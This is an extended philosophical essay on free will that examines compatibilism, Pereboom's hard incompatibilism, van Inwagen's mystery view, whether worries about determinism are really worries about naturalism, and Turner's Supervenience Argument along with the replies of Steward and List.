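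Hobart also gave an early version of the conditional analysis, so the case of Danielle and the blond puppy is a problem for him. He added that Maria has the power to vote the other way only because a law connects what she prefers with what she wills. To the objection that she didn't make her own character, Hobart replied that people blame her for what she did, not for making her character, and that a person would have to exist before herself to create her original character.

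Hobart treats an act as coming from a person's character only to the extent that her character determines it, but causes can make their effects probable without making them certain. If Maria's carelessness gave her a 70 per cent chance of voting hastily, and she did, we still learn something about her from the vote. Hobart shows that free will needs a close connection between character and action, but not that it needs determinism.

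Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong, reached a similar view in *Thou Art Physics* (2008). He called it "requiredism". He argues that choosing and planning need a lawful world, since nobody could bring about a future amid "utter chaos". He thinks people find determinism threatening because they picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, so that they don't determine whatever physics does. But a person is part of physics, so in his view asking whether Maria or her neurons decided is as confused as asking whether a hand or its fingers and thumb picked something up. He thinks the confusion survives only because people can see how fingers make up a hand but not how atoms make up a person.

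A commenter on LessWrong who identifies as a naturalistic libertarian replied that some indeterminism need not destroy rational control. If determinism is true, everything obeys the laws of nature, but people can still reason badly, because their blunders are determined too. A computer program can consult a random-number generator where that is useful and run predictably the rest of the time, so perhaps a brain can too. An animal that dodges at random is harder to catch than one with a fixed escape pattern. People never have perfect control anyway, and sometimes knocking over a cup when reaching for it doesn't show that someone lacks control of her hand.

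Another commenter answered that a random number is useful only because of how the rest of the program uses it. That is fair, but it doesn't restore the claim that free will needs determinism everywhere. Yudkowsky himself asks only for "some patches of determinism", and the libertarian can agree that Maria needs a reliable link between her decision and her arm. They disagree about whether her decision also has to be determined. The examples of useful randomness suggest that it doesn't, but they leave open whether randomness makes a choice more her own. An animal that dodges at random gains safety, but not control over which way it dodges.

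### Accepting both arguments

If the Consequence Argument and the luck objection both succeed, it seems nobody has free will whether determinism is true or false. Pereboom defends a similar view, *hard incompatibilism*, on which we lack the free will needed for basic desert in either case. He uses his four-case argument about Professor Plum to argue that determinism would rule out this kind of free will, and the disappearing agent objection to argue that event-causal indeterminism wouldn't provide it. He thinks agent causation would provide it, but that the scientific evidence is against our being agent-causes.

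Pereboom thinks agent causation is unlikely but not incoherent, so he doesn't claim that free will is impossible. He isn't a hard determinist either, since he doesn't think anyone is in a position to know that determinism is true. He also accepts some kinds of responsibility. If Maria votes carelessly, it still makes sense to ask her why she did it and whether she thinks it was right, so that she can see her mistake and do better. But he rejects the idea that she deserves to suffer for it even if her suffering would do no good. He illustrates this kind of desert with a case derived from Kant, in which a man has murdered everyone else on an isolated island and cannot be reformed. Many people feel that he deserves punishment even though it would achieve nothing, and if Pereboom is right, they are mistaken.

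Van Inwagen also takes both arguments seriously, but he believes that we have free will. *Some Free Thinking about 'Thinking about Free Will'* (Hausmann 2018) quotes a passage in which he says that there are good arguments on both sides and that "no one has ever identified a very plausible candidate for the flaw". He counts as a libertarian, since he thinks that some of our choices are undetermined and up to us, but he offers no theory of how this is possible. He thinks that if God made a thousand perfect duplicates of Jane just before she decided to speak, some would speak and some would stay silent, and nothing would explain why any particular duplicate chose as she did. Yet he thinks the actual Jane was able to do either, "in some way I have no shadow of an understanding of".

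In the *Author's Preface to the French Translation* of *An Essay on Free Will*, he says that by "mystery" he means only that no philosopher has understood free will so far, and he leaves open whether anyone could. He chooses this mystery because he finds the others larger. Compatibilists have to say that people can sometimes do something about the inevitable consequences of facts that nobody can do anything about. Those who deny free will have to say that it is never up to us what we do, and he thinks nobody facing an important choice, such as whether to report a superior's misconduct, can really believe this.

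He supports this with an example. You are in a room with one door and hear a click that may have been the lock. You can still decide whether to get up and try the door, but you can't go on deciding whether to leave, because you no longer believe that you can leave. So anyone who deliberates must believe that more than one course is open to her. A compatibilist can reply that the locked door matters because you would fail if you tried to leave, whereas determinism doesn't imply that Maria would fail if she tried to keep her hand down.

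Van Inwagen concedes that, even if the example works, our believing in free will is no evidence that we have it. Creatures who never deliberated would not survive, so evolution might have given us the belief whether or not it is true, or even consistent. He still believes in free will because he can't give up the belief, finds it wholly implausible that free will is an illusion, and thinks that morality would be an illusion without it. Most philosophers who deny free will reject the claim about morality. They can say that convicting an innocent man is wrong even if nobody deserves to suffer for doing it.

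Pereboom and van Inwagen therefore disagree largely about how much weight to give a conviction that neither can support with a theory. Pereboom treats the failure of the theories as a reason to doubt that we have this kind of free will. Van Inwagen thinks our having it is better established than any premise in the arguments against it, so he concludes that one of those arguments must contain a mistake nobody has found. Hausmann suspects the mistake is in the Consequence Argument's premise that nobody can do anything about the past. If he is right, free will doesn't need indeterminism, and the luck objection is a problem only for libertarians.

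## Whether "determinism" stands in for naturalism

Neither Pereboom nor van Inwagen thinks that chance in the laws of nature would by itself give Maria control over her vote. If they are right, it is puzzling that philosophers have argued for so long about determinism in particular, and that people who find it threatening rarely seem relieved to hear that it may be false. Perhaps these people use "determinism" for a broader idea that bothers them, namely that Maria is part of nature and her vote comes about through natural processes, as an earthquake does.

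### Two kinds of naturalism

That broader idea is naturalism, a term with "no very precise meaning" in current philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). Most philosophers like to call themselves naturalists, so they define the word more or less strictly depending on how strong their own commitments are. The entry distinguishes two kinds of naturalism. *Philosophical naturalism* is the thesis that everything that exists, including people, is part of the natural world and depends on natural processes. *Methodological naturalism* is the rule that inquiry should look only for natural causes and explanations, whatever else may exist. A coroner who believes in curses follows this rule if she looks only for poisons and injuries.

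The rule doesn't imply the thesis, since the coroner may follow it because she has no way to test for curses. In *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000), Barbara Forrest agrees that there is no logical entailment. She argues that philosophical naturalism is still the only reasonable conclusion, because the method has succeeded, it has produced an enormous amount of knowledge, and no rival method would let us learn about the supernatural.

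*Physicalism* is stronger than philosophical naturalism. Physicalists hold that mental, biological and social things are nothing more than arrangements of physical things. Their main argument starts from the *causal closure* of the physical world, the principle that every physical effect has a fully physical cause. Maria's decision makes her arm go up, which is a physical effect. If that movement also has a complete physical cause, then either it has two separate causes, each enough by itself, or her decision is itself physical. It would be absurd if everything people did had two such causes, so physicalists conclude that decisions are physical. A naturalist doesn't have to go that far. In the late nineteenth century it was common to believe that minds exerted their own nonphysical forces, which obeyed strict laws, and the encyclopedia counts this as a weaker form of naturalism.

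Determinism concerns how the state of the world at one time relates to its state at other times, whatever the world contains. So a deterministic world may or may not be natural, and the same is true of an indeterministic one:

| | Deterministic | Not deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Maria consists entirely of particles, and strict laws fix how every particle moves. | Maria consists entirely of particles, and some of the laws fix only probabilities. |
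| Not natural | Maria decides with a soul that depends on no natural process, but strict laws fix what the soul will decide. | Maria decides with a soul that depends on no natural process, and no law covers its decisions. |

Some philosophers might object that souls under strict laws are natural. If anything that obeys laws counts as natural, as those nineteenth-century mental forces did, then determinism implies naturalism and the lower left cell is empty. But few people would call a ghost natural because it followed strict laws. Leibniz's theory of mind and body is a clearer case of determinism without naturalism. He held that the two are causally independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* explain, and that God arranged the match between them, which he called a "pre-established harmony". If Maria's soul and her arm each followed a strictly fixed course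 that God had set, her world would be deterministic but hardly natural.

The upper right cell matters most here, because it may describe our world. Naturalists can restate causal closure as the principle that physical circumstances fix the *chance* of each physical event. This removes the room that some people hope chance would leave for a soul to act on the body. If physical circumstances give Maria's arm a 70 per cent chance of going up, a soul that made any independent difference would have to change that figure, which the principle rules out. A world with chance can therefore be as natural as a deterministic one.

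### The stand-in argument

No one author seems to have defended the whole argument that "determinism" stands in for naturalism, but different authors hold its parts. It can be reconstructed from them like this:

1. Nobody knows whether determinism is true, because physics leaves the question open.
2. People who feel that determinism threatens free will still feel threatened when chance is added to the laws.
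3. So what troubles them is not that the past and the laws fix a single future.
4. With or without chance, human action is the product of natural processes under impersonal laws.
5. So this is what troubles them, and "determinism" is their name for it.

Mark Balaguer, whose account of torn decisions was covered with the libertarian theories, defends the claim about physics. Pereboom accepts a version of the claim about chance, as do several popular writers who reject free will on scientific grounds. Philosophers now commonly hold that naturalism does not require determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on arguments for incompatibilism notes that a person can reject determinism and still explain human behaviour by the same kinds of events, processes and laws as everything else.

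Botting's *Consequence Arguments* (2014) comes closest in print to the conclusion. He argues that determinism is dispensable, because similar arguments would show that free will is equally incompatible with indeterminism, with fatalism and with naturalism. But he doesn't claim that people who talk about determinism are really worried about naturalism.

### What physics leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes problems with both parts of the familiar view that Newton's physics was deterministic and quantum mechanics is not. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, and in 1992 Zhihong Xia showed that gravity among five bodies can send an object to infinity in a finite time. Because Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, they also allow what philosophers call "space invaders", objects that arrive from infinity when nothing in the earlier state of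 the universe determined that they would.

John Norton found a simpler example in 2003. A ball rests on the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow it to stay there for ever, but also to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a genuine Newtonian system. Most of the known breakdowns of determinism also rely on doubtful idealisations, such as infinite space or particles without size, but it is hard to imagine a physics that uses none of them.

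Determinism is easier to maintain in special relativity, because nothing can travel faster than light. This rules out "space invaders", objects that arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. General relativity makes determinism harder to maintain, because some of its solutions contain "naked singularities", places where the theory breaks down and from which anything might emerge.

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wavefunction, a mathematical object that changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Determinism* mention theorems showing that this change is deterministic in most cases that physicists consider realistic. Whether the theory as a whole is deterministic depends on what, if anything, happens besides this change.

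- On *collapse* interpretations, including the once-standard Copenhagen interpretation, measuring a system interrupts the equation and the system ends up at random in one of several possible states. A complete description of a radium atom then gives only the probability that it will decay within a certain time. If this is right, determinism is false.
- On the *many-worlds* interpretation, nothing ever interrupts the equation. Every possible outcome occurs, each in a branch of reality that observers in the others cannot detect. The theory is deterministic.
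- On the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position and velocity, and a second equation fixes how it moves. This theory is deterministic too, and the probabilities reflect our ignorance of where the particles started.

Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as the Copenhagen interpretation, so the usual experiments can't decide between them. Critics of the Copenhagen interpretation complain that "measurement" is too vague and too human to appear in a fundamental law. Bohm's critics point out that nobody has yet extended his theory to replace the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. John Bell proposed an extension, but it is indeterministic.

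Observation can't easily settle the matter either, because a deterministic system can look random. On a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle, a tiny difference in how someone strikes the ball soon makes a large difference to its path. Recording only which quarter of the table the ball is in every thirty seconds would produce a highly random sequence. Recording its position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second would reveal a much more orderly path. An observer who finds randomness in nature may therefore not know whether it would disappear on a closer look.

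Even if some particles behave randomly, earlier events and the laws of nature might still make what happens in a juror's brain overwhelmingly likely. Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, calls such events "virtually determined". If all large-scale events were virtually determined, people would not have the kind of freedom he has in mind, which requires that some torn decisions really could go either way.

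One argument that they are comes from the philosopher Ted Honderich, who appealed to everyday experience. In his life, and presumably in his readers', no spoon had mysteriously levitated at breakfast, and every event outside the disputed case of human choice seemed to have an explanation. Balaguer replies that we constantly meet events that might be undetermined for all we know. Two children are exposed to chicken pox, and only one falls ill. A car runs out of petrol after 314 miles and not after 314.0001. There may be a hidden cause in each case, but saying that there *may* be one isn't evidence that there is. (Balaguer also lists coin tosses, a weaker example, because experimenters have found that a coin behaves the same way every time if they control the toss precisely enough.)

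Honderich also argued that brain events are determined, claiming that neuroscientists everywhere think causes necessitate their effects. Balaguer shows that this claim is false. Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals, and a standard textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott describes the release as a random process. An electrical impulse doesn't always trigger it, and sometimes it happens without an impulse. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Balaguer that nobody yet knew how much of this randomness came from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules, which classical physics could describe.

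A calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark seems to support virtual determinism. Quantum systems can be in a *superposition*, a state that doesn't yet amount to either of two alternatives. Tegmark calculated that in something as warm and wet as a brain, a superposition of large-scale states would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural processes take at least 10⁻³ seconds, ten billion times longer. Balaguer answers that this rules out only one way quantum chance could affect decisions. Random events in single molecules might still settle whether a particular neuron fires, and so which option a torn person chooses.

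That reply shows only that quantum chance *could* make a difference to Maria's vote, and Balaguer claims no more than that. He thinks there is no good evidence that torn decisions are determined or that they are undetermined. In *Why the Classical Argument Against Free Will Is a Failure*, written for general readers in The MIT Press Reader, he says that our best physical theories don't answer the question.

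### Why chance is no comfort

Many writers who reject free will don't find this reassuring, though they should if strict determinism were their only worry. In *Why do we need free-will compatibilism?* (2021), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne accepts that quantum mechanics probably makes some events unpredictable in principle, such as the decay of a particular atom. He also accepts that such events have probably affected evolution by causing mutations. But he holds that they can't give us free will, because they have nothing to do with "will" or "freedom", so he prefers to call his view "naturalism" rather than "determinism".

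Tom Clark, who writes for Naturalism.org, says the worry is about being "fully caused" by genes and surroundings we didn't choose. In *Free Will Foretold*, he asks how "a random swerve here and there" among particles could add to our control over what we do.

Philosophers such as Nancy Cartwright and Bas van Fraassen deny that there are any universal laws of nature without exceptions. If they are right, determinism is false, since it requires such laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal determinism points out that this would not automatically remove concerns about free action, which philosophers would have to rethink in light of whatever account replaced the laws.

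The threat to free will is sometimes stated without the word "determinism". In *Call Off the Hobbits*, Clark quotes a critic, Witt, who says that materialism, "also known as naturalism", takes away freedom and makes a person "nothing but a puppet", because everything she does would be "the inevitable result" of causes beyond her control. But naturalism is a claim about what people are, and it doesn't make anything inevitable unless the laws of nature are also deterministic.

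### Sliding from one word to the other

Writers often move between the two ideas in this way, and the habit has a history. Newton's physics originally placed no limit on the kinds of forces there might be, so a mental force could have arisen spontaneously when Maria made up her mind. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is conserved. Spontaneous forces might have added energy, so any mental forces had to obey strict laws. Someone who accepted this physics would naturally think that if Maria was part of the natural order, her vote was determined. James gave his lecture on determinism in 1884, when these ideas were current.

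Quantum mechanics removed this reason for linking the two ideas, but philosophers were slow to separate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on arguments for incompatibilism, older writers treated determinism as the working hypothesis of science, so rejecting it meant opposing science. Clark's article reviews an example, an undergraduate thesis that Peter B. Clark wrote at Reed College in about 1963. The thesis defines "scientific determinism" strictly, in terms of what can be deduced from a scientific theory and a description of the initial conditions. Yet it describes libertarians as thinking that a person is free only if scientific laws cannot predict and explain her choices. Laws that fixed only probabilities could also explain much about Maria's choices, and a libertarian like Balaguer would not object to them.

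The same thing happens in popular writing. Mind Matters (2019) describes a universe "totally governed by laws of nature" and adds "a deterministic universe" in brackets, as if the phrases meant the same thing. In Do the Math's *Ditching Dualism #10*, determinism amounts to the claim that nothing can override physics, which would still be true if physics were random. Coyne wrote in *A philosopher tries to rescue free will* (2017) that according to compatibilists "determinism reigns in human behavior", apart from truly random quantum events. If any such events occur, strict determinism is false.

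Jonathan Pearce makes a different jump in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #7*, where he says that science generally accepts strict laws of cause and effect, "and thus we have methodological naturalism". But methodological naturalism doesn't depend on strict laws. A physicist who thinks radium atoms decay at random still looks for natural explanations when she measures how quickly a lump of radium decays.

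Balaguer finds the same slide in Honderich's more careful work. Most of Honderich's evidence that the brain is deterministic supports only the claim that no immaterial force interferes with it. Someone who believes in undetermined neural events can accept that claim. In these texts "determinism" often means naturalism, so the stand-in argument is right about much of what people have written.

### Where the argument goes wrong

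The argument is less successful as an account of what people *should* find threatening. A worry caused by determinism can survive the addition of chance, because a person can have one objection to determinism and another to chance. A driver would object to a car with locked steering and also to one that steered at random, but it doesn't follow that she objects to something both cars have in common, such as an engine. Pereboom likewise has one argument against determinism and a different one against event-causal indeterminism.

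A fairer test would also keep determinism and remove naturalism. Suppose that Maria's vote comes from a soul that doesn't depend on any natural process, but that the state of the world before her birth, together with strict laws governing souls, entails that she will vote guilty. The Consequence Argument works as it did before. Anyone who finds it convincing should object to this case as much as to one in which neurons determine her vote, so for them "determinism" doesn't stand in for naturalism.

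The Consequence Argument also needs determinism in the strict sense, since its first step is that P and L entail V, the proposition that Maria raises her hand. Botting thinks a weaker step would be enough. If P and L entail only that V had a probability of 0.7, nobody has a choice about that probability, because nobody has a choice about P or L. Botting concludes that having a definite probability is as bad for control as being determined.

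But having no choice about the odds is different from having no choice about the outcome. To infer the second from the first by rule beta, Botting would need the premise that nobody has a choice about whether, *if* the probability of V was 0.7, V is true. A libertarian will deny this, because she thinks Maria could have kept her hand down without changing the odds. Botting's example obscures this difference. Smith chooses to drink, and the laws then give a probability of 0.7 that he will kill Jones on the road. Nothing that happens after the drinking is a choice, so it is easy to agree that Smith can't control it. To show that undetermined *choices* are also out of our control, Botting would have to rely on something like the luck objection.

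His comparison with fatalism is also awkward for him. He borrows Richard Taylor's fatalist argument about a naval commander choosing between two orders, one of which will be followed by a battle and the other not. Taylor concludes that one of the orders isn't in the commander's power, and Botting thinks the argument shows how little a consequence argument needs to assume. But almost all philosophers reject fatalism, so if the arguments really are alike, that is a reason to distrust all of them, not to think determinism is irrelevant.

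People who hear about quantum mechanics and go on worrying about free will may simply think that chance makes no practical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal determinism describes a world in which strict laws hold except that, once every thousand years, a particle appears from nowhere somewhere within a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but nobody who thought it threatened free will would feel safer there. Such a person is worried about near determinism, which is still a thesis about how much the past settles, not about whether people are natural. Coyne may partly be in this position, since he says it is unclear how much quantum events affect what people do.

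Natural causes also don't always look threatening. The same entry describes Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because he sees that a football game is starting, feels thirsty and remembers enjoying other Saturdays. These causes look like good reasons for getting a beer. Hearing that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that he will get one is much more alarming, yet Ted's thirst is as natural as anything that existed in 1900. The second description seems to alarm us because the causes lie so far outside him and leave nothing open. A defender of the stand-in argument could reply that Ted's thirst sounds harmless only because "thirst" belongs to ordinary talk about people, and that the same cause would alarm us if described as a pattern of firing neurons. That may be true of many people, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

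Methodological naturalism can't threaten free will, because it is a rule about where to look, and such a rule has no consequences for what exists. A psychologist who looks only for natural causes of Maria's vote may or may not find any, but her decision to look only there doesn't affect Maria's freedom. The threat must come from what investigators find, or from the philosophical thesis that there are only natural causes to find.

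Philosophers also dispute whether naturalism threatens free will, and the clearest evidence that it is a different worry from determinism is that some libertarians accept it. Balaguer calls the freedom he has in mind "entirely naturalistic". Decisions are events in the brain, and no soul or special kind of causation is involved. This freedom requires that some of those events be undetermined at the moment of choice. In *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, Balaguer separates whether people have this freedom from what the words "free will" mean. He argues that even if compatibilists are right about the words, it is still worth knowing whether people have the undetermined kind of freedom, which determinism would rule out. Replacing "determinism" with "naturalism" in his argument would make him say that naturalism rules out this freedom, which is the opposite of his view.

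The stand-in argument fits Coyne, who has changed his own vocabulary, and probably Witt. It doesn't fit van Inwagen, who uses "determinism" exactly as he defines it. Eddy Nahmias argues in *Intuitions about Free Will, Determinism, and Bypassing* that neuroscience and psychology pose threats to free will distinct from the traditional threat of determinism. Only surveys can show how common each worry is among people who aren't philosophers.

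The two questions can also have different answers. Compatibilism requires only that *some* deterministic world contains people with free will, and that world could be the one with lawful souls. A philosopher could therefore be a compatibilist about determinism and still hold that nobody could be free in a wholly natural world, though this would be an unusual combination. Balaguer's libertarian holds the reverse, that free people could be wholly natural but not determined. An argument that naturalism rules out free will would have to start from naturalism, as Jason Turner's Supervenience Argument does by replacing the remote past with the physical facts that underlie Maria's choice.

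## Whether free will can exist in a wholly natural world

Suppose that determinism is false but Maria is entirely natural, made of particles that move partly by chance. The Consequence Argument doesn't apply to her, because it requires that the remote past and the laws of nature entail her vote, and here they don't. In what he calls the Supervenience Argument, Turner argues that her vote still isn't up to her. It is a consequence of the remote past, the laws, and how undetermined events among her particles turned out, and none of these is up to her.

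### Turner's version of naturalism

Turner's naturalism is stricter than the thesis that people are part of the natural world. He calls an event *microphysical* if it involves only the particles and properties of fundamental physics, such as an electron gaining a certain spin. One event *supervenes* on others if those others could not all happen without it, much as a picture on a screen could not be missing if every pixel had the colour it has. His naturalism consists of three theses:

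- Every event supervenes on microphysical events. If every relevant particle did just what it did on Tuesday, Maria's hand would go up.
- Every causal relation supervenes on microphysical causal relations. If Maria's belief that the defendant is guilty helped cause her vote, a chain of microphysical causes runs from the particles that underlie the belief to the particles that underlie the vote.
- Larger events depend on the microphysical events they supervene on, and not the other way round. The vote happens thanks to the particles, as a set exists thanks to its members.

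Turner needs only weak versions of these theses, which take the laws of nature for granted. They don't require anyone to reduce psychology to physics, and they allow for chance, so libertarians who want to stay close to science could accept all three.

### The first choice anyone ever had

Turner calls an event "choosy" if it happened and someone had a choice about whether it did. He assumes that if anyone has free will, some actions are choosy, and that if some are, one of them came first. Suppose the first was Maria's vote. Then nobody had a choice about anything that happened before it, including what happened in her brain a second earlier.

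Turner doesn't have to go back to a time before people existed, because the recent past is as fixed as the distant past. The Consequence Argument starts that far back only to avoid times when people were already making choices, and Turner avoids those times by looking at the first choice.

The rest depends on where chance enters. Suppose that it enters while Maria is deliberating. An undetermined event happens in her brain, and from then on everything follows by strict law. Let H describe everything before the vote that led to it, including the chance event. As before, L stands for the laws of nature, V for the proposition that Maria raises her hand, and N for "no one has, or ever had, a choice about this". Turner can then use the same steps as Finch and Warfield's version of the Consequence Argument, with H in place of the remote past:

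1. □((H & L) → V). After the chance event, the laws leave only one outcome.
2. N(H & L). This is a premise: H was true before anyone had a choice about anything, and no one has a choice about the laws.
3. NV. This follows by Finch and Warfield's rule that if no one has a choice about something, no one has a choice about what it entails.

Suppose instead that the chance event is part of the vote itself. Turner uses *x* for one of the microphysical events that make up Maria's raising her hand, and nothing earlier determines whether *x* happens. H and L no longer entail V, but H, L and the proposition that *x* happens do. So Turner needs the premise that no one had a choice about whether all three are true.

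He can't simply combine three separate premises, because the untossed coin is a counterexample. But the coin is an exception only because tossing it might have falsified "it doesn't land heads", might have falsified "it doesn't land tails", and *would* have falsified the two together. An untossed die is not an exception. Throwing it might have produced a one or a six, but it could also have produced a four, so throwing it would not have ensured that "it lands neither one nor six" was false. Maria's case is not an exception either, because nothing she could have done on Tuesday might have falsified H or L.

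That leaves *x*. Turner distinguishes two ways of controlling something. Maria can indirectly prevent a match from lighting by soaking it or removing the oxygen, because dryness and oxygen are part of what would make it light. She has *direct* control over something if she can prevent it without being able to affect anything else that makes it happen. People plausibly control their decisions directly. If Maria says that she could have decided to acquit and someone asks how, "by deciding to" is a good answer. But if she says that she could have stopped an electron from gaining a certain spin, and answers the same question with "by stopping it," she is claiming a very mysterious power.

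Maria therefore has no direct control over *x*. She has no indirect control either, because she could only exercise it through the causes of *x*, which are already past. So she has no choice about *x*, and hence no choice about her vote. But her vote was assumed to be the first action anyone had a choice about. The same reasoning applies to any other candidate, so there was no first such action, and nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

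The argument has the same gap as the Consequence Argument. It doesn't cover possible worlds where people have always existed, because in those worlds there was no first choice. Turner accepts that he has shown at most that people like us, in a universe like ours, can't have free will if naturalism is true.

### Could Maria control her particles?

A libertarian who wants to resist has to address *x*, perhaps by claiming that a decision is just the firing of a single neuron. Direct control over decisions would then include direct control over something very small. Turner answers that even the simplest mental activities seem to need at least a few hundred stimulations of neurons. Even one firing involves a huge number of particles, and because neurons are the brain's smallest computing units, it is hard to see how anything smaller than a firing could be a decision.

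Turner says that Maria controls the electrons in her nerves through her intention, which makes the nerves work, and the nerves move her toes. He agrees that electrons move whenever she wiggles her toes and that there is nothing mysterious about this, which makes it tempting to say that she controls her particles by doing larger things. But if an accident severed her spinal cord and the electrons one day inexplicably began to flow properly again, nobody could explain this by saying that she got them moving by wiggling her toes.

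The toe example is an imperfect match, since a nerve signal comes before the wiggle and causes it, whereas *x* is part of the vote. Balaguer, who takes torn decisions to be undetermined events in the brain, could say that Maria's deciding partly consists in *x*, so she doesn't have to act on the electron first. Turner would reply that, by his third thesis, the vote happens thanks to *x*, so she can't control *x* by controlling the vote. But the third thesis is only about what makes the vote happen, so Turner needs the further claim that control has to run in the same direction.

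But a libertarian can't easily reject that further claim. Turner derives it from the principle that anyone who can prevent something must either control it directly or be able to affect something that makes it happen. He thinks Finch and Warfield's rule is attractive because of this same principle. If Maria could make V false without being able to affect what makes it true, it is unclear why she would need to be able to falsify the past or the laws just because they entail V. A libertarian who rejects the principle for particles but keeps the rule for the past would need a reason besides getting the result she wants.

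Turner therefore thinks that a libertarian who accepts the Consequence Argument has to reject naturalism. To avoid this, she would have to deny free will, give up the rules the argument uses, say that free will doesn't require having a choice (which would make the argument irrelevant), or accept direct control over particles. Turner admits he can't refute someone who accepts direct control, but he thinks most people drawn to naturalism would find it incredible. The problem affects several well-known theories. Laura Ekstrom uses the Consequence Argument to defend her incompatibilism, and Robert Kane, who warns against looking for free will "outside of the natural order", is committed to accepting at least part of the argument.

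The luck objection was already supposed to put libertarians in this position, but Turner thinks they can escape its formal version. That version assumes that no one has a choice about whether, given her reasons, Maria votes guilty, and a libertarian can reply that Maria might control the vote directly. The Supervenience Argument is meant to block that reply for libertarians who are also naturalists. It raises no new problem for compatibilists, because anyone who already thinks that Maria was able to do something that would have required a different past or different laws can say the same about *x*.

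### Laws that leave something for animals to settle

Helen Steward, a libertarian and an atheist, rejects the idea that free will needs anything outside nature. In *Libertarianism as a Naturalistic Position* (2016), she argues that libertarians invite suspicion by discussing only human beings, as if people were an exception to the natural order. She defends *Agency Incompatibilism*, the view that determinism is incompatible with agency itself, which she thinks all animals above a certain low level of complexity have. How a dog moves, for example, is up to the dog in at least some respects, whereas the sea has no control over whether it crashes on the rocks.

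For Steward, agency is a "two-way" power to do something or not to do it. On her view, someone can act even if she couldn't have refrained from that kind of action. For example, Maria may have been unable to keep still, but if she was really acting, she could at least have moved at a different speed or in a different direction.

People often make such movements without deciding to. Maria twirls her hair while she listens to the testimony, without having wanted or chosen to. This is a problem for the conditional analysis of ability, on which she could have refrained if she would have refrained had she wanted to. If her wants play no part in the twirling, it is hard to see how they could explain her power not to twirl.

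Steward thinks philosophers who regard determinism as the scientific view have learned the wrong physics. The familiar deterministic laws describe closed systems, which exchange no energy or matter with their surroundings, but animals are open systems. The second law of thermodynamics says that disorder never decreases in an isolated system, so an animal has to keep finding food to hold itself together, and it has to work out where to direct its efforts as its surroundings change. Steward sees no reason to assume in advance that evolution solved this problem with a deterministic mechanism. She concedes that physics leaves both possibilities open. A determinist can say that whatever disturbs a closed system also has deterministic causes. Steward can't disprove this, but she regards it as a metaphysical opinion that physics doesn't support.

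If the laws don't determine Maria's vote but fix only its probability, the luck objection returns. In *Laws Loosened* (2022), Steward denies that every event must either follow from the laws or have its probability fixed by them. She imagines a world whose only law is that anything red turns blue after ten seconds and red again ten seconds later. The law has no exceptions, but everything else is chaos. Our world has many more laws, but she thinks they too might *constrain* what happens without dictating it. Similarly, a country's laws may require people to vote without specifying the minute.

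Something still has to settle what the laws leave open. Steward says that things, including people, settle it through their own powers, a view that goes back to Aristotle. On the more common view since Hume, only events cause events, so whatever the laws don't settle looks like chance. On Steward's view, Maria herself settles how she votes, and the vote is neither determined nor random.

Steward can therefore avoid Turner's conclusion, but only because she rejects part of his naturalism. If an animal as a whole settles what the laws leave open, its parts sometimes do what they do because of the whole, so causal relations among particles don't fix all other causal relations. Steward says that Kane's theory would need the same kind of "top-down" causation, which she calls a heavyweight addition. Her own libertarianism is naturalistic in the looser sense that it gives human beings no special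 status, doesn't involve God and doesn't contradict any established law.

Steward's view contradicts the principle that physical circumstances fix the chance of every physical event. If that principle is true, neither a dog nor a soul can make an independent difference. Steward is right that nobody has shown that physical laws cover everything that happens inside an animal, but she doesn't point to any experiment in which an animal's behaviour departed from them.

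Steward also argues that no future science could refute the belief that there are agents. Scientific enquiry is something agents do, so a scientist who gave up the belief could no longer make sense of her own work. This is a good reason to think that agents exist, but not that they need indeterminism. Steward says the second claim needs a separate argument.

### An agent cause that a naturalist could accept

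In *Free Will and Naturalism*, Kevin Timpe and Jonathan Jacobs report a near consensus among philosophers that naturalism is incompatible with libertarian free will. But they aim to show that even agent causation, which critics find the spookiest part of libertarianism, can have a place in a naturalistic theory of the world. Neither is a naturalist, so they present their framework as one that naturalists should be able to accept.

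Turner doesn't claim to have refuted the agent-causal theories of O'Connor and Clarke, who also consider their theories naturalistic. He notes that they can accept something like his first thesis, since Maria's causing her decision might never vary unless something among her particles varied too. But he defines "naturalism" to exclude their theories, because her causing isn't supposed to depend on microphysical causes. He also sets aside a theory on which a person's causing does supervene on the causing done by her particles. Such a theory would give Maria's vote two causes, her and the particles, and would have to explain what she adds. Whether a libertarian can be a naturalist therefore depends partly on whether naturalism is a thesis only about what exists or also about what does the causing.

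### One physical state, several open actions

Christian List thinks it is a mistake to look for free will among particles. In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), he defends "compatibilist libertarianism", the view that free will requires alternatives and alternatives require indeterminism. He holds that this indeterminism is needed only at the level at which we describe people, so physics can be deterministic.

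His argument uses the fact that many different arrangements of particles can amount to the same state of mind. In a toy model, suppose Maria could be in only three physical states at noon, numbered 1 to 3, and the laws lead from each to exactly one state at one o'clock.

| Physical state at noon | Maria at noon | Physical state at one o'clock | Maria at one o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undecided | 4 | Hand up |
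| 2 | Undecided | 5 | Hand up |
| 3 | Undecided | 6 | Hand down |

At the physical level, state 1 always leads to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6. At the level of the person, "undecided" covers states 1, 2 and 3, and it can lead to a raised hand or a lowered one. Maria's state of mind still supervenes on her physical state, since each physical state goes with only one state of mind. So a world can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another.

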